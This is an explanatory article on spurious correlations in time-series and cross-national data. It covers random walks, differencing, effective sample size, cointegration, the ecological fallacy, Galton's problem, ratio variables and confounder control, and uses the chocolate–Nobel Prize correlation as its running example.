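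Steady trends cause a similar problem. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, shows that if two series have straight-line trends, r approaches 1 or −1 as the record gets longer, however their fluctuations are related. Suppose each series rises every year by a tenth of the standard deviation of its random scatter. We should expect a correlation of about 0.64 over 46 years and about 0.97 over 200, even if the scatter in the two series is unrelated.

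The philosopher Elliott Sober used trends to challenge Reichenbach's common cause principle. In his example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain correlate because both rise over time, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. According to Johansen, Kevin Hoover replied that this is a nonsense correlation, because Sober had inferred a true correlation from a coefficient calculated on trending data. They disagree partly about what counts as a correlation. As long as both trends last, bread prices will help someone guess the sea level, so in that sense the association is real and non-causal. But knowing that bread was unusually expensive in a given year doesn't help them guess whether the sea was unusually high.

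### Other coefficients fail too

Replacing r with a correlation based on ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme values, doesn't solve the problem, as Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in November in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*. They studied Spearman's coefficient, which correlates the ranks of the values, and Kendall's, which is based on how often two series both rise or both fall between any two dates. For long independent walks, the standard deviation is about 0.471 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.328 for Kendall's. Kendall's coefficient is on a different scale, so its smaller spread doesn't make its test safer. In simulations with 2,000 points, the usual 5% tests for both coefficients gave false alarms about 94% of the time.

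In the same month, Zhu and Xie (2026) showed in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that distance correlation fails as well. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and can detect curved relationships that r misses. It averaged about 0.50 between independent walks, whether they had 50 points or 5,000. The average between the individual steps of the same walks fell from 0.244 to 0.025 as the number of points grew.

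They also ran permutation tests, which gave false alarms for 94% of pairs of walks with 100 points, and for all 300 pairs they tried at both 500 and 2,000 points. Shuffling the years makes a smooth series jagged. The test therefore compares the correlation between two smooth series with correlations between a smooth series and a jagged one, which are nearly always weaker.

A better benchmark is the correlation between simulated random walks. Xie and Zhu found that only 5% of pairs of independent walks exceeded about 0.81 on Spearman's coefficient or 0.60 on Kendall's. When they used these figures as thresholds on new walks, the false alarm rate was close to 5%. The thresholds are right only for random walks, though, and the test can miss real connections. In one of their examples, the squares of one walk's steps completely determine the other walk's steps, but for long walks the test detects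 this no more often than it gives false alarms.

### Plotting the series and correlating the changes

The quickest check is to plot both series against time, because a scatter plot doesn't show the order of the years. If both series mostly drift in the same direction, they share little more than that direction, and two unrelated drifting series have an even chance of drifting the same way. Yule's marriages and deaths are an example. If two series share twenty separate rises and falls, coincidence is a much less plausible explanation. But this check relies on judgment by eye, and Yule cautioned that curves that look like a good match may not survive strict analysis.

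It also helps to plot a regression's residuals, the gaps between the actual and fitted values. The Durbin–Watson statistic summarises their autocorrelation. It is about 2 if successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 if they strongly resemble each other. Granger and Newbold had seen an equation with an R² of 0.99, meaning it accounted for 99% of the variation, but a Durbin–Watson statistic of only 0.093. They argued that such an equation must be wrongly specified, however well it fits.

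The next step is to correlate year-to-year changes instead of levels, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose one series runs 10, 12, 13, 16, 17, 20 and another runs 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14. Their levels have a correlation of 0.96 because both series rise. But the first series changes by 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 and the second by 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. These changes have a correlation of −0.91 because the two series tend to rise fastest in different years.

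Differencing turns a random walk back into its independent steps. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one explanatory series, it cut the false alarm rate from 76% to 8%, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%, given only 100 trials. They also describe a study that regressed consumption in the United Kingdom on two other economic series from 1947 to 1962. R², adjusted for the number of explanatory variables, was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

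However, a weak correlation between changes doesn't show that two series are unrelated. Suppose two thermometers measure the temperature of the same lake. The temperature changes each year by a random step with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 units. Over 100 years, the correlation between the two thermometers' readings will typically be around 0.75. The expected correlation between their yearly changes is only 1/9, or 0.11, because each change contains one real temperature step and the errors of two readings. With 99 yearly changes, a correlation of 0.11 isn't statistically significant.

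Using ten-year changes would raise the expected correlation to 0.56, but a century contains only about ten separate decades, and a correlation of 0.56 isn't significant with ten data points either. Differencing also hides effects that take years to appear, unless the analyst compares changes in one series with later changes in the other. More generally, Zhu and Xie point out that a test on changes answers a different question from a test on levels. Granger and Newbold recommended analysing both and interpreting the results together.

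Messerli's graph compares countries, not years, but differencing could still be useful. A researcher could test whether the countries whose chocolate consumption grew most went on to gain the most laureates. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as climate. Messerli's data can't be used for this test because they give only one chocolate figure for each country.

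### Removing trends

Instead of taking differences, an analyst can fit a line or curve to each series and correlate what is left. Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, did this with Yule's marriage and death figures. He removed a curved downward trend from both series, along with the part of each year's value that was predictable from the previous two years. The correlation fell from 0.952 to 0.003 (p = 0.985), leaving essentially no linear relationship between the two series.

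The result depends on choosing a suitable curve. A straight line won't remove a trend that changes direction, and *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2008) lists broken trends among the patterns that produce false regressions. A random walk has no fixed trend, so fitting a line to one leaves slow waves that can still correlate by chance. A very flexible curve can absorb the movement that a real cause produced. Unless analysts settle on a curve in advance, they can also try different ones until they get the result they want.

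Removing trends can also remove the effect being studied. Johansen criticises a reported correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.000000016) between temperature and the rate of sea level change. He is right that the p-value means little when both series have trends. But there are good physical reasons to expect warming to raise the sea level, since water expands as it warms and melting land ice adds more water. If the effect is slow, most of the evidence for it in these records will be in the trend.

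### Effective sample size

Another approach keeps the original series but counts the data points more honestly. The effective sample size is the number of independent data points that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. A common formula, used for instance in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*, is

effective n = n × (1 − a₁a₂) / (1 + a₁a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the autocorrelations of the two series from one data point to the next. If either is zero, nothing is lost, so it is safe to correlate a smooth series with one that has no pattern over time.

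Suppose we have 46 years of data and both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9. The product of the autocorrelations is 0.81, so the effective sample size is 46 × 0.19 / 1.81, or 4.8. The 46 years carry about as much information as 5 independent points. With 46 independent points, a correlation of 0.29 would be significant at the 5% level, but with 5 the correlation would have to reach 0.88.

With 5 points, Yule's correlation of 0.9512 has a p-value of about 0.013, which is far less impressive than odds of many millions to one but still below 0.05. The correction is too weak for series like his because the formula assumes that each series fluctuates around a fixed average, and both of his have long declines. If the autocorrelations were 0.95, the formula would give 2.4 points, too few to test the correlation.

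The formula also assumes that autocorrelation fades quickly, which may not be true of real data. In an index of wheat prices in western Europe from 1545 to 1844, Yule found an autocorrelation of 0.92 between consecutive years and 0.53 between years 40 apart, where the formula assumes about 0.04. For two 300-year series like this one, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 24. A fuller version, described in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, adds up the autocorrelations at every distance. Using Yule's values for distances of up to 40 years, it gives an effective sample size below 10.

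The fuller version has to estimate many autocorrelations from limited data, and it sometimes produces a negative variance, which is impossible. Researchers then often use the ordinary sample size instead, which removes the correction. Bartlett's method, another common version, is accurate only when the true correlation is zero, according to *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*. That is good enough for testing whether a link exists, but not for estimating its strength. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, developed a more general formula for brain scans.

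Simulation avoids some of these formulas. *Tropical volcanoes synchronize eastern Canada with Northern Hemisphere millennial temperature variability* used 1,000 random series for each real one, with the same autocorrelation from one point to the next, to check how often random series correlated as strongly as the real ones. This is like a permutation test that keeps the smoothness of the data, though it still depends on choosing the right kind of random series.

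These corrections work best for stationary series, which keep returning to a fixed average and have a constant spread. In *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, Ernst and Huang (2025) studied a simple type in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent series of this type shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. But Granger, Hyung and Jeon found in *Spurious regressions with stationary series* that the uncorrected test remains wrong even for very long series. The significance threshold shrinks at the same rate as the correlations, so more data doesn't lower the false alarm rate. If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the rate stays at about 53% instead of 5%.

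### Cointegration

Cointegration tests are designed to detect real long-run links, which differencing and detrending can both discard. Two series are cointegrated if each one wanders like a random walk but some combination of them, such as their difference, keeps returning to a fixed level. For example, the readings of the two thermometers in the lake both drift without limit but differ only by measurement error, whereas two independent random walks would drift apart.

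According to *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, Clive Granger came up with cointegration while trying to refute econometrician David Hendry's criticism of Granger's work with Newbold.

A simple test has three steps:

1. check that each series behaves like a random walk
2. regress one on the other
3. test whether the residuals also wander or keep returning to zero.

The third step needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary test because fitting the regression makes the residuals as small as possible, so they look more stable than they are.

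Johansen applied a more elaborate method to quarterly interest rates in Australia and the United States from 1972 to 1991. The correlation between the two rates was 0.60, which he considered hardly useful. The cointegration analysis showed that the Australian rate tended to stay about 3 percentage points above the American one. When the gap was wider or narrower, the Australian rate moved to correct about 17% of the deviation in the next quarter, while the American rate showed no clear response. Ignoring the model's other short-term effects, this correction would remove half of any deviation in about a year.

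Cointegration tests need a lot of data, because in a short record a gap that slowly returns to its usual level is hard to distinguish from one that never does. With 46 yearly values, the test could easily miss a real link. It can also give false positives, especially when someone searches many pairs of series for one that passes. Even a genuine result doesn't show that either series affects the other. The thermometer readings stay together because both depend on the lake's temperature, and heating one thermometer would not change the reading on the other.

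## When the data points are countries

Yearly figures mislead because each year resembles the one before. Countries similarly resemble their neighbours and the countries they share a history with. Country data also has two problems of its own: national averages can hide what individuals do, and per-head figures share a denominator, population.

### What averages say about individuals

Messerli used data about nations to examine a hypothesis about people. Neumark (2017), in *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, describes the ecological fallacy as the mistaken assumption that an association between two variables is the same among individuals as it is among groups.

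The classic demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, separately across individuals aged ten and over, the 48 states, and nine large regions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
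| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The second row is more alarming because the sign changes. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. But immigrants mostly settled in states where literacy was high, so states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

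*Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025) shows how this can happen with a made-up example of sixteen people in four groups. In the first group, the four people have values of 0, 1, 0 and 2 on one variable and 3, 0, 2 and 0 on the other, so those who are high on one are low on the other. The same is true in the other three groups, but both averages rise from each group to the next. The correlation is 0.998 across the four pairs of group averages but −0.07 across the sixteen people.

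Robinson worked out how the two levels fit together. His equation can be rearranged as

r (individuals) = √(B₁B₂) × r (between groups) + √[(1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)] × r (within groups)

where B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variation in each quantity that lie between groups rather than within them. Suppose average chocolate consumption and average scores on a memory test had a correlation of 0.791 across countries, but only 5% of the variation in each lay between countries. The national pattern would then contribute just 0.05 × 0.791, or 0.04, to the correlation among individuals. If chocolate eaters did slightly worse than their compatriots, with a correlation of −0.1 within countries, the overall correlation among individuals would be about −0.06.

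### Asking the laureates

The obvious remedy is to ask laureates what they eat. *Chocolate habits of Nobel prizewinners* (Golomb, 2013) reports a survey of 23 male winners of the prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics. Ten of them (43%) said they ate chocolate more than twice a week, compared with 25% of 237 well-educated men of similar age (P = 0.05).

This is the right kind of data, but the sample is very small. The 95% confidence interval for the laureates' 43% runs from about 26% to 63%. If one fewer laureate had reported eating chocolate that often, the p-value would have been about 0.14. The men also answered after winning, so we can't tell from their answers whether the chocolate came before the prize-winning work.

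Golomb also pointed out that laureates might understate their chocolate consumption to make their success look like native talent, that chocolate eaters might live longer and so have more time to win, and that the laureates might have been joking. Three said that chocolate had contributed to their prize and two that they had won in spite of it, but most denied any link.

### When group data is the right data

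The ecological fallacy is an error in one kind of inference, from groups to individuals, so it doesn't make group-level studies worthless. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, argue that epidemiologists have become too quick to trust individual data over group data. Some causes, such as living in a democracy, exist only at the group level. A person's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on their own behaviour and on how common the infection is in the population.

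Group data can also avoid biases that affect individual data. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may be more careful than those who don't, so comparing the two groups' injuries can mislead. A law requiring helmets gets more people to wear them without making anyone more careful, so the change in injuries after the law could be better evidence of the helmets' effect. Loney and Nagelkerke treat such a law as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes people's exposure (here, helmet use), affects the outcome only through that exposure, and shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome.

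These conditions are strict, and even the helmet example may not meet them. After Australia introduced helmet laws, surveys found that the number of children cycling fell by more than the number wearing helmets rose. The laws therefore also affected injuries by reducing cycling.

The chocolate graph is much further from meeting the conditions. No outside influence led some countries to eat more chocolate, and the countries differ in many other ways. Loney and Nagelkerke also doubt that national consumption reliably indicates how much chocolate the laureates ate. The graph doesn't rule out the possibility that academics eat less chocolate than anyone else in their country.

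Still, pointing out the ecological fallacy doesn't show that chocolate has no effect. It also doesn't rebut a claim made only about nations, such as that countries that eat more chocolate win more prizes, because that claim is about the averages Messerli plotted. To judge that claim, we need to know how much evidence 23 countries provide.

### Galton's problem

In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton warned that societies with the same custom might have got it from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) gives a modern example. Languages that use one word for both "hand" and "finger" are significantly more likely to be endangered or extinct. Most of the recorded languages with this feature come from North America and Australia, where colonists suppressed Indigenous languages of all kinds. The pattern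 therefore depends largely on what happened on two continents, even though the data contain hundreds of languages.

Roberts and Winters wanted to show how easily such links turn up. They compared traffic deaths per head with linguistic diversity (the chance that two random residents have different first languages) across 117 countries. More linguistically diverse countries had more deaths per head, even after they controlled for nine factors: total GDP, GDP per person, population, population density, length of the road network, migration, latitude, longitude and whether the country is in Africa. The p-value was about 0.003. They give r as 0.45, but their test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 once the controls are included.

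Roberts and Winters think instability is a more likely reason that countries with more languages have more dangerous roads than people misunderstanding each other because they speak different languages. Nine controls didn't remove the correlation because none of them measured stability. A linguist might not think to control for it, as Roberts and Winters point out, though a political scientist probably would.

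Roberts and Winters then combined their own results with published ones into a chain of correlations. Linguistic diversity correlates with climate, climate with afternoon naps, naps with simpler verbs, and simpler grammar with larger populations. The chain continues through extramarital sex, the number of sounds in a language, migration, collectivism, genes and tonal languages, which use pitch to tell words apart. Tonal languages correlate with acacia trees, and countries with acacia trees have more traffic deaths, which brings the chain back to where it started. Roberts and Winters consider some links well supported, such as the one between population size and grammar. But every link has a significant p-value, so significance alone doesn't distinguish the well-supported links from the rest.

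The correlation between naps and verb complexity disappeared when Roberts and Winters allowed for which languages descend from a common ancestor. Across 127 languages, it went from −0.36 (p = 0.006) to 0.017 (p = 0.9). They also tested the link between acacia trees and tonal languages separately in eight language families, and found it significant only in the Niger-Congo family of Africa.

Losing a correlation this way doesn't refute the hypothesis behind it. Bromham and Yaxley examined the theory that tonal languages develop in humid places because dry air makes pitch harder to control precisely. Across 527 languages, humidity and tone were clearly associated (p = 0.001), but humidity no longer helped predict tone once the model accounted for where the languages are spoken. The theory could still be true, but these languages aren't good evidence for it, because location explains the pattern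 equally well.

### How many countries are 23 countries?

*You've got data on 35 countries, but it's really just N=3 groups* (2018) discusses a similar complaint from Jon Baron about a study of inequality and gender gaps in mathematics. Baron noticed that the study's 35 countries fell into a few distinct groups, one of them northern European.

Messerli's 23 countries can be sorted into roughly five groups:

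- Nordic: Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden
- English-speaking: Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States
- central Europe and the Low Countries: Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland
- southern Europe, with France and Brazil: Brazil, France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain
- East Asia: China and Japan.

A rough formula for the effective sample size is

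effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × s₁ × s₂]

Here s₁ is the correlation between the chocolate figures of two countries in the same group, and s₂ is the same correlation for laureates. The formula multiplies the two, like the formula for autocorrelated series. The number m is the size of a country's group, averaged over all countries. With groups of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 2, m is (16 + 25 + 36 + 36 + 4) / 23, or about 5.1.

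If both correlations are 0.5, the effective sample size is 23 / (1 + 4.1 × 0.25), or 11.4. The table shows how the p-value of r = 0.791 changes as the countries within each group become more alike.

| Similarity within groups (s₁ and s₂) | Effective sample size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.15 |

These figures are only illustrative. The formula is an approximation that works less well for small samples, and someone else might group France with Belgium, or put Poland in a group of its own. The formula also treats the groups as unrelated, although four of the five are mostly European or settled largely from Europe, so even the lower rows may overstate the evidence.

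In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) measured how much of the variation between nations is associated with location and shared ancestry, using languages to trace ancestry. For measures of economic development and cultural values, the share was often more than half. They didn't study chocolate or Nobel Prizes, but if the data for these are similar, a realistic p-value is probably between 0.003 and 0.05. Chance would still be a fairly poor explanation of a single comparison chosen in advance. But even a p-value of 0.003 would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, whereas 7 in a million would remain significant after a correction for thousands.

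Adding more countries from the same groups would barely increase the effective sample size. If the similarity is 0.8, doubling the size of every group, to 46 countries in total, raises it only from 6.4 to 6.7. Adding countries with separate histories would increase it much more.

### How often researchers correct for this

Claessens and colleagues also reviewed 100 highly cited cross-national studies, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 42% of the development papers and 8% of the values papers included an analysis that tried to correct for links between nations. Across the 4,308 analyses in these papers, they estimate that about 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values did so. They found no sign that corrections had become more common over time, and papers in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to include one.

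The usual corrections also don't work well. Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated variables for 236 nations. When location accounted for 80% of the variation in both, an ordinary regression gave a false positive up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Controlling for latitude left the rate above 50%, and controlling for continent left it at 35%, since countries still resemble their neighbours within a continent. A model in which similarity fades with distance lowered the rate to 23% and could still detect real correlations of moderate size. Controlling for the average of the explanatory variable within 2,000 km lowered it to 6% but missed more real correlations.

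Location and ancestry need separate treatment, because related nations can be far apart, like Spain and its former colonies in South America. When shared ancestry accounted for 80% of the variation, the false alarm rate was 36%. None of the simple controls reduced it much, but a model based on the family tree of languages eliminated the false alarms.

Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 prominent published correlations that they had reproduced. After they allowed for location and ancestry, six were compatible with no association. This makes those six much less certain than they looked, but it doesn't refute the original papers. The reanalysis mostly covered simple correlations without the papers' other controls, and the six associations could still be real.

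A reader without the software can still label the points on a graph by region, as Bromham and Yaxley recommend. If the regions form separate clumps, the graph provides less evidence than its number of points suggests. Bromham and Yaxley also call any p-value from such data meaningless. This seems too strong, since a p-value that allows for the clustering can still be informative. However, the uncorrected p-value shouldn't be taken at face value.

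### Dividing by population

In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson described how unrelated numbers can produce a correlation. Someone takes three different bones, each from a different random skeleton, and divides the lengths of the first two by the length of the third. Over many such sets, the two ratios will correlate, for the same reason that Lumley's name lengths per head correlated with laureates per head.

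Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an approximate formula for the correlation between the ratios when the three original quantities are unrelated:

r = v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

Each v is a standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and v₃ is the value for the shared denominator. If all three are equal, r is 0.5. One of the book's exercises uses Pearson's figures for skulls, which varied by 3.89% in breadth, 3.50% in height and 3.24% in length. The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth divided by length and height divided by length, even if the three measurements come from different skulls. In *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, Kronmal (1993) complained that researchers had largely ignored such warnings.

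The effect can be much stronger for countries, because their populations vary more than bones do. Here are eight invented countries:

| Country | Population (millions) | Chocolate (thousand tonnes) | Laureates | Chocolate per person (kg) | Laureates per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
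| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Total chocolate and total laureates have a correlation of exactly zero, and neither is related to population. But the per-head figures have a correlation of 0.78, almost the same as Messerli's.

This works only because the invented totals, like the lengths of countries' names, don't grow with population. If chocolate consumption is roughly proportional to population, dividing by population gives how much a typical person eats, and the same goes for prizes. In *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, Kuh and Meyer (1955) worked out exactly when correlating two ratios gives the same answer as correlating the totals with the denominator held constant.

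A little algebra shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a country's laureates (L) depend on its total chocolate (C) and its population (P), so that L = a + bC + cP. Dividing everything by P gives

L/P = a/P + b(C/P) + c

An analyst who regresses L/P on C/P alone leaves out a/P, which is large in small countries. Unless a is zero, the coefficient for chocolate per head can then include the effect of having a small population. Adding 1/P to the regression fixes this, and in the eight-country example it reduces the coefficient for chocolate to exactly zero. Firebaugh and Gibbs (1986), in *Using Ratio Variables to Control for Population Size*, used simulations to compare dividing by population with controlling for it separately. They found that dividing looks inferior only because comparisons usually omit one of the terms, and that it often does better when that term is included.

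They also warn that errors in the population figures can seriously distort ratios, but this is unlikely to matter for Messerli's countries. If the population figures were off by about 1% and the true per-head rates varied by about 50%, Yule's formula would give a correlation of only 0.0004.

The shared denominator may have strengthened Messerli's correlation slightly, but judging by the graph, probably not by much. Greece and Portugal have small populations but are near the bottom on both measures, and Germany has a large population but is near the top for chocolate. Messerli's hypothesis is also about how much each person eats, so chocolate per head is the right quantity to study. The similarity between related countries weakens his p-value far more than the shared denominator does, and the lack of data on individuals weakens his conclusion about the brain more.

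## Controlling for confounders

Even if chance can't explain the correlation in Messerli's graph, wealth might, since rich countries can afford both luxury foods and well-equipped laboratories. A confounder is a third factor, like wealth here, that affects both quantities and so makes them correlate. Researchers try to remove the influence of wealth by comparing equally wealthy countries, which is called controlling or adjusting for wealth.

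### Comparing like with like

In an invented set of eight countries, the four poorer ones eat 2 or 4 kg of chocolate per person and have 1 or 3 laureates per 10 million people, with one country for each combination. The four richer ones eat 6 or 8 kg and have 5 or 7 laureates, again with one country for each. Across all eight, r is 0.8, almost the same as Messerli's. Within each group r is zero, because the countries that eat more chocolate have no more laureates than the others.

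Splitting the data like this is called stratification. It reveals a causal effect only if, within each group, the amount of chocolate a country eats is as good as random. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* calls this condition conditional ignorability and describes it as fundamentally untestable.

We can test the narrower claim that wealth explains the whole correlation. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's version of the common cause principle, two quantities become independent once their common cause is held fixed. So if wealth alone produces the correlation, it should disappear among countries of equal wealth. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* says that comparing such countries would probably show the correlation isn't causal, but calls this a conjecture.

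*チョコレートとノーベル賞* ("Chocolate and Nobel Prizes"), a set of Japanese study notes, reprints more recent figures for the same 23 countries, along with GDP per head. Among the eleven countries with a GDP per head between $40,000 and $55,000, from Japan to Australia, the correlation between chocolate and laureates is still 0.63 (p = 0.04). Without Japan, which eats by far the least chocolate of the eleven, it is 0.56 (p = 0.09). Eleven countries are too few to be conclusive, and the richer ones still tend to eat slightly more chocolate, but the correlation doesn't disappear as it does in the invented example.

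Regression uses all the countries at once. It finds the values of a, b and c that make this equation fit best:

laureates = a + b × chocolate + c × GDP

Here b is the number of extra laureates per 10 million people associated with an extra kilogram of chocolate among countries with the same GDP per head. In the Japanese notes, the slope falls from 2.7 when chocolate is the only predictor to 1.5 when GDP is included, a drop of a little under half. Regression uses the data more fully than stratification, but it assumes that the relationships are linear and that the chocolate slope is the same in rich and poor countries.

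### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two quantities after a linear adjustment for a third. One way to calculate it is to predict chocolate consumption and laureates separately from wealth, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors. The result shows whether countries that eat more chocolate than predicted also tend to have more laureates than predicted.

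There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations. For chocolate (x), laureates (y) and wealth (z), it is

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that wealth would create by itself. In the eight invented countries, being rich has a correlation of 0.894 with both chocolate and laureates. The product is 0.8, which equals the observed correlation, so the partial correlation is zero.

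Maurage, Heeren and Pesenti (2013), in *Does Chocolate Consumption Really Boost Nobel Award Chances?*, published all three correlations for Messerli's countries. They are 0.79 for chocolate and laureates, 0.66 for GDP per head and laureates, and 0.73 for GDP per head and chocolate. Wealth alone would create a correlation of 0.73 × 0.66, or 0.48, so

partial r = (0.79 − 0.48) / √[(1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.66²)] = 0.31 / 0.51 = 0.60

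The significance test for a partial correlation is the same as for an ordinary correlation, except that each control reduces the effective sample size by one. With 23 countries and one control, t is 3.36 and the p-value is about 0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation is 0.24 to 0.82.

Based on these numbers, wealth seems to explain only part of the correlation between chocolate and laureates and to leave a substantial correlation behind, although people often say that it explains the graph. Maurage and colleagues tested whether this correlation was significantly stronger than the two involving GDP, and found that it wasn't. They didn't calculate the partial correlation, so their test doesn't show how much of the correlation would remain among equally wealthy countries.

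The p-value of 0.003 is still calculated as if the countries were independent. If they carry as much information as about 11 independent countries, the p-value rises to about 0.06.

### Dummy variables for regions and years

Some confounders are hard to measure but are shared by a whole region, such as climate or a long tradition of universities. An analyst can control for these without measuring them by adding dummy variables, which are columns that contain 1 for countries in a given region and 0 for all others. With five regions, the regression needs four dummy variables, and the fifth region serves as the baseline. This has the same effect as subtracting each region's average from its countries' figures, so Denmark is compared only with other Nordic countries.

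The table applies this to the figures in the Japanese notes, using the five groups from the discussion of Galton's problem.

| Controls | Extra laureates per 10 million for each extra kg of chocolate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.0002 |
| GDP per head | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Region | 3.2 | 0.004 |
| GDP per head and region | 2.3 | 0.04 |

Controlling for region makes the slope slightly steeper. The Swiss eat more chocolate than the Poles and have far more laureates per head, and the same is true of the British compared with Canadians. The correlation therefore doesn't come only from differences between regions, such as northern and southern Europe. But these regions are broad, so controlling for them, like controlling for continent, only partly solves Galton's problem.

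Year dummies do the same job for data that follow several countries over time. If chocolate consumption and scientific output both rose almost everywhere, pooled data would show a correlation even if scientific output grew no faster in the countries where chocolate consumption grew fastest. A dummy variable for each year removes whatever affected all the countries equally in that year, such as a worldwide trend or a recession. Adding one for each country also removes lasting differences between countries. Neither removes a confounder that changes at different times in different countries, such as a national expansion of universities. Both need several years of data for each country, which Messerli didn't have.

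### Why the reanalyses disagree

Roberts and Winters collected their own figures and found a correlation of 0.73 between chocolate and laureates. When they controlled for GDP per head and average temperature, chocolate was no longer a significant predictor (p = 0.07). Their test statistic corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.40.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.40 comes largely from differences in the data. A partial correlation depends on the difference between two numbers of similar size, so small changes in the inputs can change it a lot. In Roberts and Winters's figures, GDP correlated at 0.70 with laureates. Their two correlations, combined with the 0.73 that Maurage and colleagues found between GDP and chocolate, give a partial correlation of 0.45 before any adjustment for temperature. The figures in the Japanese notes give 0.41 with GDP as the only control.

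A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the remaining correlation is zero. The 95% confidence interval for Roberts and Winters's result runs from about −0.04 to 0.71, which includes both zero and 0.60. If the true partial correlation were 0.40, a study of 23 countries with two controls would reach p < 0.05 less than half the time. So the two results are compatible, even though only one is significant.

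Doi, Heeren and Maurage (2014), in *Scientific Activity Is a Better Predictor of Nobel Award Chances*, used data from 220 countries and regions, including about 150 that had never had a laureate. They averaged consumption from 1961 to 2009 instead of using a single year, though they measured consumption of cacao beans, not chocolate. Their other predictors were GDP per head, the share of GDP spent on research, the number of scientific papers, and milk and wine consumption.

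Their method, hierarchical partitioning, divides the credit for a prediction among variables that overlap. It adds a variable to every possible combination of the others and averages the improvement in R². The Japanese notes provide a simple example. Chocolate alone accounts for 49% of the variation in laureates, GDP alone for 52%, and both together for 60%. Chocolate adds 49 percentage points if it is added first, but only 8 if it is added after GDP. Its share is the average of those two figures, or about 29 points, and GDP's share is 31.

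Doi and colleagues found that papers contributed most to R², followed by research spending. Cacao contributed less than 0.1, but this was still 3.53 standard deviations above what shuffled data produced, and their threshold was 1.65. They concluded that their results refute the idea that eating more chocolate could raise a country's chances of a Nobel Prize.

Cacao's share was small but beat chance, and neither finding is strong evidence about a causal effect. If chocolate added nothing after GDP in the two-variable example, it would still get half of its 49 points, because the average includes the case in which it is entered first. Cacao could therefore beat chance even if wealth explained its entire correlation with laureates. A small share doesn't show that the effect is small either, because the share depends on which other variables are in the model.

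*Chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates* (Prinz, 2020) controlled for GDP, research spending and the number of papers, and still found a positive correlation, according to *チョコレートとノーベル賞*. Prinz used a two-stage Heckman selection model that first estimates which cases end up in the sample, then corrects the main regression for that selection. According to the notes, it remains unclear whether chocolate has a real effect or another confounder explains the correlation.

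The results of these analyses differ less than their conclusions do. Each still finds some association between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates, but none shows that it is causal.

### What the controls leave behind

Controlling for a badly measured confounder removes only part of its influence, and what remains is called residual confounding. Maurage and colleagues compared a single recent year's GDP with prizes going back to 1901, but one recent year can be a poor measure of a country's wealth over that period. Ireland's GDP per head, for example, is second only to Switzerland's in the Japanese notes, but Ireland was one of western Europe's poorer countries for most of the twentieth century.

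If recent GDP is an imperfect measure of the wealth that mattered, with errors unrelated to chocolate and prizes, its correlations with both will be too low. For wealth to account for all of the 0.79 correlation between chocolate and laureates, recent GDP would need a correlation of about 0.78 with the relevant wealth, which doesn't seem far-fetched for figures up to a century apart. However, true wealth would then need correlations of about 0.93 with chocolate and 0.85 with laureates, which are very high for a single factor.

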